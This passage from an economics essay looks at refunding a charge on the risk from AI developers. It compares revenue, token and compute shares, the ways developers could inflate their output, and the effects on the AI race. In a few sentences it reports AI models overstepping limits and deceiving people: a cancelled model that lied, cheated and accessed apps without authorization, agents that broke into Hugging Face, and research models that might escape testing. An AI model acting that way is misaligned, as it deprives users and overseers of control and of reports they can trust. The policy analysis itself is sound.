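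The two companies count revenue differently, though. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue would be about $70 billion.

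For an earlier comparison, You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026, of which Anthropic had $9 billion. A pool of just these two would look like this:

| | Anthropic's share | OpenAI's share | Anthropic's effective charge | OpenAI's effective charge | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
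| Start of 2026, each company's own method | 30% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| Autumn 2026, each company's own method | 62% | 38% | 38% | 62% | 47% |
| Autumn 2026, both on Anthropic's method | 54% | 46% | 46% | 54% | 50% |

Anthropic's effective charge would have dropped from 70% to 38% of the nominal rate in less than a year, with no change in the rules. With two firms, the average effective charge can never exceed 50% of the nominal rate.

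The obvious gap is Google, whose parent, Alphabet, reported cloud revenue of $30.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure includes much besides AI models, such as computing power that Google rents to Anthropic, and excludes consumer subscriptions to Google's Gemini app. If Google's models earned $30 billion a year, an invented figure, the average effective charge for the three companies on Anthropic's accounting method would be 62%. Anthropic would face 55%, OpenAI 61% and Google 83%.

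Comparable figures are also missing for Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the Chinese developers, so any estimate of revenue shares in the wider pool is a guess. Adding one or two large sellers would matter more than settling how OpenAI counts its partner sales, since three equal firms would each face 67% of the charge and five would each face 80%.

### Shares by tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are the closest equivalent in AI to a physical unit of output, but public token counts are too incomplete to calculate each developer's share of the pool.

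Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports about 22 billion tokens a minute, or 32 trillion a day. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) describes the same measure as "direct API use by our customers", which means use by other companies' software and excludes Google's own search engine and the Gemini app. Google's effective charge can't be calculated without matching counts for the other American developers, but it would be 50% if they together processed as many tokens as Google, and 75% if they processed three times as many.

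A pool that included China would be much larger. Hale (2026), in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*, puts Chinese use at over 140 trillion tokens a day. Google would have about 18% of the combined total, so its effective charge would be about 82% of the full charge. Adding OpenAI and the other American companies would raise Google's effective charge, while counting Google's use in its own products would lower it.

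Token shares would also differ a lot from revenue shares because prices vary widely. OpenRouter runs a marketplace for models from dozens of developers. In its *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 78% of tokens in the week of November 23. Closed models took nearly three-quarters of spending, so their tokens cost about ten times as much on average. A closed developer with 30% of spending and average closed-model prices would have only about 9% of tokens. Its effective charge would be 91% of the nominal rate if the regulator measured output in tokens, compared with 70% if it used revenue.

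Anthropic's share of output would probably be smaller measured by tokens than by revenue. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic earned the most of any developer in July 2026, with high prices and lower volume. If the regulator counted tokens, Anthropic would keep more of its incentive to reduce risk but get a smaller refund.

### Shares by computing power

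The most complete figures are for computing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models. It measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Pool share | Effective charge | Effective charge in a pool twice as large |
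| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 72% | 86% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 74% | 87% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 81% | 90% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 84% | 92% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| Average for the five | | | 78% | 89% |

The share effect looks milder here than when shares are measured by revenue, mainly because this pool has five members instead of two. The result is close to the 80% of the charge that five equal firms would face.

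The average is more reliable than the individual figures. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million. If the other four are held at their central estimates, DeepMind's effective charge could be from 64% to 82%, but the average would stay between 75% and 78%.

The last column shows the effect of every user of AI chips joining the pool. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, so the pool would at least double. However, Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising and other business. That compute would count toward their own shares, so the column overstates how much their effective charges would rise. The December 2025 estimates don't cover Chinese developers, so they can't be used to calculate a pool of the leading American and Chinese companies.

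These shares are also a year old, and the top two or three places may have changed. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling.

### Inflating output, and missing some of it

A refund gives developers a reason to report as much output as they can. To compare the three measures, suppose the charge brings in $10 billion a year, another invented figure.

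If that amount were refunded only to Anthropic and OpenAI, in proportion to revenue, each would receive about 7.6 cents per dollar of sales. If OpenAI changed its accounting method, its share would rise from 38% to 46%, and its refund by about $800 million, without adding any customers. A regulator can deal with this by requiring all firms to use the same method.

Sales between affiliates are harder to police. A company could have its advertising division buy models from its AI division at any price it chose, and count the payment as output. In the pool above, an extra $1 billion of such sales would bring the smaller company about $47 million. Counting only sales to independent customers would stop this, but a developer that gives its models away, or builds them into an ad-funded search engine, would then appear to produce very little. "Independent" is also hard to define in an industry where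 a cloud provider may own part of a developer, rent it chips and sell its models.

Refunds per token would be the easiest to exploit. If the pool processed 100 trillion tokens a day, the $10 billion would come to about 27 cents per million tokens. On OpenRouter in early November, customers who mostly ran agents, software that carries out long tasks with many calls to a model, paid an average of 12 cents per million. A developer with 30% of the pool would lower the refund on its other tokens by adding more, but it would still gain 19 cents per million added, so it could give away tokens that sell for 12 cents and still make money.

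A developer could raise its token count without inventing customers. Agents send the same instructions and files back to the model at every step, and 99% of the tokens in agentic use on OpenRouter in October were input. A developer could design its agents to reread more than they need to. It could also change how its models split text, so that the same sentence contains more tokens.

A regulator could weight tokens by type. OpenRouter's customers pay nearly 8 times as much for a new input token, and 28 times as much for an output token, as for an input token the provider has stored. Weights based on such prices would remove much of the gain from rereading stored tokens, but prices change quickly. The average price per token on the platform fell by 84% between January and November. Irwin and colleagues propose staged audits to verify token counts, which would detect made-up tokens but not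 real tokens that serve no purpose.

A $10 billion refund, divided among the five developers in the table in proportion to their compute, would come to about $1,600 a year per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for that much compute in 2024, or $17,000 a year. The refund would therefore cover only about a tenth of the cost, and no company would rent chips just to collect it. But the scheme would penalize efficiency, because compute is an input. A developer that found a way to run the same model on half the chips would lose half of its refund for that model's chips.

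The regulator would also have to decide whether to credit compute to its owners or its users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A refund to owners would go mostly to cloud companies. With a refund to users, it would be unclear who should get credit when cloud companies run OpenAI's models for their own customers. This use could equal as much as 25% of the compute OpenAI controls directly, and crediting OpenAI with that much would raise its share of the pool from 28% to 33%. Measuring output by revenue might miss this use altogether, because Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of its income from hosting OpenAI's models since April 2026.

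Models that a company uses only for its own research are a more serious omission. They bring in no revenue and process no customer tokens, but they could still cause harm, for example by escaping a test environment. If the charge covers them but the output measure doesn't, the company pays for their risk and earns no refund on their use. It then has a reason to release them, which could add to the risk. If neither covers them, the company has a reason to keep its most dangerous models for internal use. Measuring output by compute avoids both problems because compute includes research. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training.

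Open-weight models create the opposite problem, because once other people run the model on their own machines, the developer has no revenue, tokens or compute to report. The developer would therefore get almost no refund to offset a charge on the harm such models cause.

Revenue from independent customers, calculated with a single accounting method, is probably the least bad measure of output for the refund. Auditors already check companies' revenue, and someone has to supply the money for each dollar of fake sales. The regulator would still need separate rules for models that companies use internally and for open-weight models.

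### Remedies for a very small pool

Raising the charge would be awkward because the companies' shares are uneven and change quickly. To give Anthropic the full incentive in the two-company revenue pool, a regulator would have to set its rate at 1.4 times the intended charge at the start of 2026 and 2.6 times by autumn. Adjusting each company's rate every year would punish growth, but without adjustments the rates would soon be wrong.

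A partial refund would work better. If the government kept half of the money, the average effective charge would rise from 47% to 74% in the same pool, and from 78% to 89% in a pool of the five developers in the compute table. Keeping half would also limit the gains from colluding.

Basing each company's refund on the others' risk restores the full charge in theory but works poorly for two or three unequal companies. Suppose the larger company has $81 billion in sales and expected harm of 5 cents per dollar of sales, while the smaller has $50 billion and 10 cents. At a charge of $1 per $1 of harm, the regulator would collect about $9 billion and owe $10.6 billion in refunds. It could balance the budget by dividing each company's payment among its rivals, but with only two companies, each would pay the other. The rule also assumes that competitors are a fair benchmark, which is doubtful if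 one mostly sells coding agents and another runs a social network.

A fixed rebate also restores the full incentive, but rapid growth makes it risky for the budget. A rebate meant to pay out $10 billion on the two companies' sales at the start of 2026 would have been 33 cents per dollar of sales. By autumn it would have cost almost $44 billion a year. Revenue from the charge might have grown too, but not necessarily as fast.

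The government could instead fix the total refund in advance, announcing that it will divide, say, $10 billion among the developers in proportion to output, whatever the charge brings in. A developer that reduced its expected harm would then keep the whole saving, because the total refund would stay the same. The developers as a group would still pay the full charge on any harm they failed to prevent. This works much like tradable permits allocated by output, which also have no share effect on abatement. A developer that inflated its output would take money from the other developers, not from the government, so the others would have a reason to report it.

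A fixed total looks like the best option for a pool this small and volatile. Its main weakness is that the government has to stick to it. If officials set next year's total equal to this year's revenue, much of the share effect returns after a delay. If they negotiate the total, the developers will lobby over the amount.

### Adding smaller developers or companies that use AI

Adding smaller developers would raise the largest developers' effective charges only modestly, because pool shares depend on output rather than the number of members. Suppose ten companies with sales of $2 billion each joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and all twelve used Anthropic's accounting method. Anthropic's effective charge would rise only from 46% to 53%, and OpenAI's from 54% to 59%. In the invented pool of four, raising the largest developer's effective charge from 60% to 90% would require newcomers that together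 produced three times as much as the original four combined.

Companies that deploy AI, such as banks and software firms, could supply that much output. The regulator would first have to avoid counting sales twice. If a customer pays a software company $100 and the company passes $40 of it to a developer, the pool's output should be $100, not $140.

A bigger difficulty is that most of the money could go to deployers. If deployers sold three times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined and paid no risk charge of their own, Anthropic's effective charge would rise to 87%. But of every $10 billion the two developers paid, the deployers would receive $7.5 billion without doing anything to reduce risk. The government could give the developers the same incentive by refunding a quarter of the money and keeping the rest.

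Deployers control some of the risk, for instance when they decide what an agent may do without asking a person. That is a good reason to charge them for that part, and once they pay, they have some claim to a refund. But bringing them in only to dilute the developers' shares would be an expensive way to fix the share effect.

### Sharing safety methods and agreeing not to use them

A refunded charge discourages developers from working together in ways that lower expected harm, such as sharing a test for dangerous behavior. It also encourages them to agree to spend less on safety, because the refund makes such an agreement profitable.

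Suppose again that the invented pool of four has equal expected harm per unit of output and $10 billion in charges. If the smallest developer shares a method that cuts the others' expected harm by 10%, the others pay $900 million less in charges and the smallest loses $90 million of its refund. The largest developer would lose $240 million by sharing the same method. The same problem arose with the Swedish boilers, but with only four companies, each can see more clearly how much it would lose by sharing.

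By contrast, if all four developers agree to drop a costly safety measure, their joint net payment stays at zero. Fixing the total refund corrects both incentives, because sharing a method no longer reduces the refund and dropping a measure increases the group's net payment.

ARI's proposed credit could also help with sharing, because companies would have to publish their findings, subject to security limits, to claim it. A regulator could attach a similar condition to the refund.

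The two kinds of cooperation can be hard to tell apart from outside, since both involve engineers from rival companies discussing safety. A useful check is whether the agreement sets a minimum number of tests, which leaves each developer free to run more, or a maximum, which does not. Even a minimum needs watching, because developers might have an unspoken agreement to do no more than that, and regular meetings and shared data would help them quickly notice if one of them broke it.

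The European Commission's case against the German carmakers shows that competition law can apply to an agreement to hold back a technology that reduces harm. It doesn't settle how authorities would treat AI developers that share safety research. If a government wanted to encourage such sharing by exempting it from competition law, the exemption should cover shared methods and minimum standards, but not agreements that limit how much safety work each developer does.

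## Whether a charge on AI risk should preserve output

Refunding a risk charge in proportion to sales would keep AI cheaper and more widely used than a charge without a refund would. The usual arguments for protecting output partly apply to AI. But much of the risk from AI may come from building models rather than selling them, whereas smoke comes from production itself.

### Users, market power and scarce chips

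Benefits to users are not enough to justify an output subsidy, though they are the most obvious reason to protect output. Suppose AI causes 10 cents of expected harm per dollar of sales, and a plain charge adds those 10 cents to the price. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites short-run estimates that the price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one, so use would fall by roughly 10%. The customers who left would be those who valued the service at less than its full cost, including the harm.

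The case for a refund is stronger if AI also helps people who don't pay for it. For example, a company that uses a model to fix a flaw in free software protects everyone who runs that software. If such benefits came to 10 cents per dollar of sales, they would offset the harm, and a full refund would be about right. But these benefits are hard to measure, and the size of the refund doesn't depend on them.

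Market power is a second reason. In Cournot competition between equal firms, the gap between price and marginal cost, as a share of the price, is one divided by the product of the number of firms and the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 1.1, that is 45% for two firms and 23% for four. Epoch AI cites a gross margin of 40% for Anthropic in 2025, and PitchBook (2026) infers about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. These figures are consistent with a market with very few competitors, but they don't prove that developers restrict output. Gross margins also have to pay for research, and they may be high because chips are scarce.

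If chips limit output, a plain charge may not reduce it much in the short run. According to Anthropic's securities filing, which Gan quotes, demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. Suppose a developer has enough chips to serve 100 units, the running cost is 6 per unit, and customers will pay 12 for the last one. A charge of 3 per unit cuts the developer's margin from 6 to 3, but it still sells all 100 units at 12. A refund would return the developer's money without helping customers.

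This example assumes that the chips have no other use, but Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". A charge only on customer use would therefore push some chips into training more capable models. A refund on sales would help keep the chips serving customers, but so would charging for the risk of training. A charge without a refund would also make new data centers less profitable, so the argument for protecting output gets stronger over several years.

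### Leakage to open-weight and foreign developers

A charge on leading American developers could drive customers to developers outside the scheme. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones. They already handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so they are an alternative for a lot of work.

Suppose outside developers pick up half of the use that charged developers lose. The best subsidy is then half of the full refund if the outside developers' models are as risky as the charged developers' models, and the full refund if they are twice as risky.

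Because open-weight models lag some months behind closed ones, they are worse substitutes and may also be less capable of serious harm. But users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model once people have downloaded it. Customers also seem willing to pay much higher prices for closed models, though the two kinds of model often do different work. A further 10% on the price would probably not drive most of these customers away.

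An output refund does nothing to stop developers from moving risky training abroad. A government could instead charge every developer that sells to domestic customers, wherever it trains its models, much like a border charge on imports. Open-weight models may have no seller to bill, but the government could charge the cloud companies that host them.

Leakage can also occur through weaker safety standards. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival outside the scheme could therefore make OpenAI's models riskier even if it took none of OpenAI's customers, and a refund would not prevent this.

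Governments may also worry that their country will fall behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in which, if the race is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. If *W* is close to zero, the loser does almost as well as the winner, and leakage is a weak reason to protect domestic developers. The paper argues that self-interest could even lead countries to agree to a moratorium.

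### Holding back a release

A developer can reduce risk by not selling a model. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to build into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

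OpenAI made this decision without a risk charge. A plain charge would have given it another reason to hold the model back, and a refund would have weakened that reason. To see by how much, take an invented pool that sells $100 billion of AI a year and pays $10 billion in charges. A developer with $30 billion of those sales has a new model that would add $3 billion in sales, $1.2 billion in profit before the charge, and $1.5 billion in expected harm:

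| Refund | Charge on the new model | Increase in the developer's refund | Gain from releasing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1.50 billion | $0 | −$0.30 billion |
| Half of the revenue | $1.50 billion | $0.34 billion | +$0.04 billion |
| All of the revenue | $1.50 billion | $0.68 billion | +$0.38 billion |
| Fixed total of $10 billion | $1.50 billion | $0.20 billion | −$0.10 billion |

With a full or half refund, the developer releases the model. Under the full refund, $0.48 billion of the increase is the developer's own extra charge being returned, and the other $0.20 billion is a larger share of the money the pool was already paying. A fixed total removes the $0.48 billion, which is enough to change the developer's decision in this example.

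Releasing the model would still do more good than harm if customers gained more than $0.3 billion beyond what they paid for it. In that case, a plain charge would keep a worthwhile model off the market. A refund would prevent this, but it would also encourage releases that customers value much less. The developer gains less from releasing the model now if it would otherwise fix it and sell it three months later, because waiting would then cost it only a quarter of a year's profit and refund.

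### Risk that does not grow with sales

Shelving a model also leaves some of its risk in place, because the developer has already trained it and may keep using it. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had considered its "highest-risk workloads" to be large training runs and internal use of its most advanced models, which would pose risks even if OpenAI had no customers.

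Much of developers' computing also doesn't serve paying customers. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Compute is a poor measure of risk, but the figure makes it doubtful that risk rises in proportion to sales.

A simple way to describe this is to split a developer's expected harm into a fixed part, *F*, and a part that grows with output, *q*:

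**total risk = *F* + *v* × *q***

**risk per unit of output = *F*/*q* + *v***

Here *v* is the risk that each extra unit adds, for example because a customer may misuse the model. If *F* is large, a developer can reduce its risk per unit just by selling more.

Suppose that four equal developers each have an output of 100 and a total risk of 100, and that the charge is 1. Each pays 100 and gets 100 back. One of them then doubles its output by finding new customers, while the other three stay the same:

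| Fixed part of its risk at the start | Total risk after doubling | Risk per unit | Charge paid | Refund | Net receipt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| 80 | 120 | 0.6 | 120 | 168 | 48 |
| 0 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

In the first row, the developer halves its risk per unit without reducing total risk, and the other three pay it 60. In the second, the developer receives 48 even though total risk rises by 20. Growth goes unrewarded only in the last row, where risk is proportional to output, as in most of the pollution examples.

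The general formula follows from the earlier analysis of large firms. With a pool share of *h*, one more unit of output earns a developer

***t* × (1 − *h*) × (average risk per unit − risk added by the unit)**

In the second row, this is 0.75 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6 for the first extra unit. Hagem and colleagues' blast furnace is a similar case. The formula also covers risk that grows faster than sales, perhaps because large numbers of AI agents interact in dangerous ways. If an extra unit added 2 to risk while the average stayed at 1, the developer would pay a net 0.75 for it. The refunded charge would still discourage growth, but less than the plain charge of 2.

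When most of a firm's risk is fixed, serving another customer barely changes its bill, so a plain charge does little to discourage sales. Adding a refund therefore raises output above what it would be with no policy. In the earlier Cournot example with four firms and a unit cost of 20, output is 64 with no charge. If each firm has a fixed risk of 160 and pays a charge of 1 per unit of risk, output stays at 64 without a refund and rises to 69.5 with one, because the firms compete for shares of the 640 they paid in.

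That extra output isn't harmful in itself, because serving more customers adds no danger if risk is fixed, and four Cournot firms sell too little anyway. The bigger worry is what developers will do to win those customers.

### Effects on the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016) showed how the value of finishing first can weaken developers' incentives to be safe. A refund can change that value. When risk is proportional to sales, a charge without a refund makes it less profitable to win customers, and a full refund cancels this effect. When risk is fixed, the charge is the same whether a developer wins or loses, but a refund makes winning more valuable because the winner receives more of it.

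Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, provides numbers that can illustrate the difference. In this model, each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster development raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's business. A lab slows down only if another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least a certain amount, its hurdle:

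**hurdle = *Nr* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π***

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs and a prize worth half the total, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. The labs put 50% of their compute into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative inputs, not forecasts.

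Now suppose that the winner's charge, or its refund if risk is fixed, equals 20% of the prize. Considering only this effect on the prize, the hurdle becomes:

| | Plain charge | Full refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk proportional to sales | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Risk independent of sales | 8.3% | 8.9% |

The refund speeds up the race in both rows compared with a plain charge, but it makes the race faster than it would be with no charge only in the second row. The effect on the prize could also disappear if a plain charge reduced the rest of each lab's value by the same 20%, because the prize would then keep its share of the total and the hurdle would stay at 8.3%.

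These differences are small compared with what the charge itself might do. Each of the three labs ignores the losses that a catastrophe would cause the other two. Gan finds that if each lab counted those losses, the hurdle would fall to 2.75%, research to 3.1% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. A risk charge could have this effect if the regulator measured the risk correctly.

A refund would weaken the charge. Each lab already bears a third of the industry's losses, and the charge would cover the other two-thirds. If an equal refund returned a third of the charge, the lab would count 1/3 + (2/3 × 2/3), or 7/9, of the losses. Its hurdle would be 2.75% ÷ 7/9, or about 3.5%. Gan's other results imply that the chance of catastrophe would then be between 33% and 49%, far below the 75% without a charge. In this model, a refunded charge would be much better than no charge, though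 worse than a plain one. A charge that also covered harm to people outside the industry would slow the race further.

A refund could attract new developers, which would reduce the share effect but might intensify the race. In Gan's baseline, labs put 11% of their compute into research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. If each new lab instead adds its own risk to the total, labs may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the calculations for up to five labs.

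### Whether the refund pays for safety

A refund with no conditions attached does not make more safety work worthwhile, though supporters might reply that developers could spend the money on it. A profit-maximizing developer that can raise money from investors will already spend on safety until the next dollar no longer pays for itself, and the charge can raise that amount. Cash could matter more to a developer with limited funds. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's projection of a $5.2 billion loss for 2025, but a company in that position could just as easily spend a refund on training a bigger model.

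*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the related question of how the price of compute affects safety. In its model, developers divide compute between performance and safety, and better-performing systems can be harder to make safe. If developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely when the extra compute improves safety more than the resulting gain in performance reduces it.

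Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, performance and safety both grow with the square root of the compute devoted to them, and cheaper chips lead developers to double the compute they use for each. The chance of disaster then falls to 8.5% if a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of safety by 0.5%, but rises to 11.7% if it lowers them by 1.5%. A refund based on compute would work like this price cut, so whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on how hard it is to keep stronger models safe.

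Jensen and colleagues also find that helping a somewhat more safety-conscious developer can backfire, because its rivals cut corners to keep up. A refunded charge moves money from riskier developers to safer ones, but a rival that cut corners would also pay more, so the danger of backfiring is probably smaller. In their model, a very large subsidy to one developer reliably improves safety by discouraging everyone else from competing. A refund shared among several developers would be too small to do that. These results come from testing many combinations of parameter values, and the model doesn't let developers leave the market.

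Even when safety spending rises, a race can undo some of the benefit. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, but research also rises from 50% to 75% of compute, leaving none for customers. An output refund might also help by drawing chips out of research, an effect the model leaves out because its labs gain nothing from serving customers during the race.

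That side effect would probably be modest. If a refund led the three labs to move a tenth of their research compute to customers, the formula for arrival dates gives a delay of about 0.6 months. A refund would also make it more expensive to use chips for safety, since those chips could be earning refunds. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers.

Other recent models are less informative about refunds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the speed of safety learning as given, so it cannot show whether more money would buy more safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leading firm may race to a chosen distance ahead of safety, then pause until safety or its rival catches up. An output refund would make pausing more expensive if the rival won customers in the meantime.

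### Full refund, partial refund or none

The best payment per unit of output equals the correction for market power, plus the gains to people who don't pay for AI, plus the harm avoided at developers outside the scheme, minus the harm from a faster race. If a full refund would be 10 cents per dollar of sales, it is justified when the best payment is also about 10 cents. If the best payment is 4 cents, the regulator should refund less than half. If it is zero or negative, the regulator should refund nothing.

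A full refund is most plausible if risk comes mainly from customers' use, customers would readily switch to outside models that are at least as dangerous, and very few developers compete. A plain charge is better if training and internal use cause most of the risk, or if chip shortages mean a charge would hardly affect prices. The most useful evidence would show how incidents and near misses vary with a developer's sales, and where customers go when a closed model's price rises.

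The evidence so far is against a full refund. OpenAI says its highest risks are inside the company, and the market-power argument for a refund is uncertain while chips are scarce. The best reason for a partial refund is leakage, since open-weight models are close behind.

A regulator could also split the charge in two and refund only the part for risks that arise from customers' use. The developer whose fixed risk was 80 and whose output doubled from 100 to 200 would pay 100 and get back 20 before doubling, then pay 120 and get back 40 afterwards. Its net bill is 80 either way, so it has no reason to expand just to collect a refund. It still has a full incentive to make training safer, because the charge on training risk is not refunded.

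The drawback is that the regulator must decide which risks come from training and which from use. Developers would want to classify as much of the risk as possible as coming from use, because charges on use would be refunded. They would also pay a combined net 320, so this scheme would be harder to pass than a full refund. If that made the charge politically impossible, a full refund might still be better than no charge.
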